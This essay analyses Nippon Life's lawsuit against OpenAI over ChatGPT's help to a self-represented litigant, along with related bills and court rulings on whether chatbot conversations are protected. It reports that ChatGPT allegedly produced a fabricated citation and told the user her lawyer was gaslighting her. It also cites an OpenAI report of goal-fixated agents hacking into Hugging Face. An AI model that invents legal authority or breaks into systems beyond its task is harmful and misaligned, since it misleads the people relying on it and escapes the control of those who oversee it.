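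These laws began as a way to protect clients. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes how loose the rules used to be. In 1842, New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practice law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution extended it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its Supreme Court refused to accept a legal paper that an unlicensed agent had signed, saying the restriction protected the client against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". When corporations later began doing legal work, Illinois banned that too, in a separate 1917 law.

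The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 over ChatGPT's help to Graciela Dela Torre, who tried to reopen her settled disability claim. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Nippon alleges that she used ChatGPT to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and then to bring a new lawsuit after the court refused to reopen the old one. Nippon counts more than 60 filings across both cases, with at least one fabricated citation.

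Nippon accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, interfering with the settlement contract, and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. It is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* reports that Nippon has also asked for a permanent injunction to stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice to individuals.

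In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. On the licensing claim, it argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, as MIT Technology Review reported. On the other two claims, it argued that ChatGPT only predicts suitable words and so cannot have the knowledge and intent the law requires. The company also described ChatGPT as a tool that improves access to justice.

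Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. It argued that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model, and knew of Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. It also cited Stanford research finding that AI agents persist, adapt and strategize, behavior the law associates with intent. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough to show intent, and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome.

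Nippon later cited OpenAI's report that its AI agents had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In the report, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal and willing to go to extreme lengths. Nippon argues that this contradicts the claim that ChatGPT only predicts words.

Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT's legal work but denies that it can give legal advice. The two claims are in some tension, but both can be true. A legal handbook is also helpful, and it isn't considered to be practicing law. The harder problem for OpenAI is that ChatGPT is much more like the unlicensed friend than a handbook when it reads a letter from someone's lawyer, tells them the lawyer is gaslighting them and drafts a motion about their case.

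Nippon's claim about the settlement looks weaker. OpenAI would normally have to know about a contract to interfere with it on purpose. A general program for monitoring chats doesn't show that anyone at the company knew Dela Torre had signed a release. The Hugging Face report doesn't help much either, because it concerns different agents doing a different task.

Nippon also bases its licensing claim on Illinois' older statute for unlicensed individuals, although the 1917 law against corporations providing legal services seems to fit OpenAI better. The licensing rules were meant to protect the person receiving the advice, who in this case is Dela Torre, but the party suing is her opponent, Nippon.

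A federal judge in Texas applied these laws to software in 1999, ruling that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, amounted to practicing law without a license. The Texas legislature quickly changed the law to allow such programs if they clearly stated that they did not replace a lawyer, and an appeals court then threw out the ruling. Lawmakers could respond the same way if Nippon wins.

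*Nippon Life* was still pending on October 9, 2026, according to Kalish, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss has been reported since. The injunction Nippon wants would stop ChatGPT from advising people with sound claims as well as those with hopeless ones. Those who could afford a lawyer would hire one, and the rest would switch to another chatbot or go without help.

Damages alone could have a similar effect. Suppose a chatbot company earns $20 a month from each user, and answering a user's legal questions creates a 1-in-10,000 monthly chance of owing an opponent $300,000. The expected cost is $30 a month per user, so the company would do better to refuse all legal questions. Refusing would lose it at most $20 a month per user, while a user with a good claim might lose thousands of dollars. A narrower rule could make the company liable only when its chatbot ignored an obvious warning,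 such as a letter from the user's own lawyer saying that the case was closed. That would encourage companies to fix the worst advice while still answering legal questions.

### Bills against chatbot lawyers

New York lawmakers are considering a bill, S7263, that would bar chatbots from impersonating lawyers. MIT Technology Review reports that the ban would apply even if the chatbot told users they were talking to a machine. Users harmed by a chatbot could sue its provider. The bill fits the original purpose of the licensing laws better than *Nippon Life* does, because it would give the right to sue to the person who got the bad advice.

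The effect on access to justice depends on what counts as impersonation. If the bill covers only a chatbot that calls itself a lawyer, companies can comply easily and people lose almost nothing. If it also covers a chatbot that gives the kind of advice only a lawyer may give, companies would have to stop their chatbots from telling the tenant whether the officers broke the law. A disclaimer would not solve the problem, because notifying users is not enough under the bill.

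Either version would do little about court overload, because a person can use a chatbot to draft 50 motions even if it never claims to be a lawyer. The narrow version might still prevent some misplaced trust, although Dela Torre presumably knew that ChatGPT was not a lawyer and still believed it over her own lawyer.

Bills proposed in Congress, including Senate bill 3062 and House bill 7985, would similarly ban chatbots that pose as lawyers, doctors and other licensed professionals. As of June 2026, none had gained much support.

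### Whether an opponent can read the conversations

Someone who prepares a case with a chatbot leaves a written record of their questions, doubts and mistakes, which the other side may ask for during discovery. Two legal protections might allow the person to withhold it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential conversations with a lawyer about legal advice. Work product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, and in federal civil cases it applies to a party's own work as well as a lawyer's.

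MIT Technology Review reports that federal courts disagreed in early 2026 about whether people's exchanges with AI chatbots are protected from disclosure. In February, a court in Michigan ruled that a self-represented woman's conversations with ChatGPT about her case were work product, so her opponent could not see them. On the same day, a court in New York ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered documents a criminal defendant had created with Claude. The New York court reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that users have no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality" because AI companies can disclose their data to others.

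In March, Judge Braswell in Colorado sided with a self-represented litigant. She accepted that AI companies collect users' data, but wrote that this "does not eliminate all expectations of privacy". Courts have remained split since then.

The Michigan and New York rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Michigan case involved a person acting as her own lawyer in a civil case, where preparing the case was her job, while the New York case involved a criminal defendant. But the New York court's point about AI companies would apply to everyone, and it goes too far. Email providers also store people's messages and can sometimes disclose them, yet that does not usually strip an email to a lawyer of its protection. William Garfinkel, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut, also sees a good argument for giving conversations with chatbots some protection.

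Litigants can also weaken their position by using a chatbot conversation as evidence. In a 2025 New York state court case that Ropes & Gray lists, a plaintiff introduced part of a ChatGPT transcript while questioning the defendant's representative under oath. The excerpt summarized an article that the plaintiff later could not find. The judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over the whole transcript.

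Even if these conversations were protected, the other side could still get the facts. If the tenant owed two months' rent, the city's lawyer could question the tenant about it under oath. Without protection, the city might also learn from the transcript that the tenant doubted one officer's identity, or had asked whether $8,000 was a good settlement, and would then know how little to offer. A tenant with a lawyer could discuss the same things in private, but one who fears that the city will read the chat may leave out awkward facts, and will then get worse advice about whether to sue.
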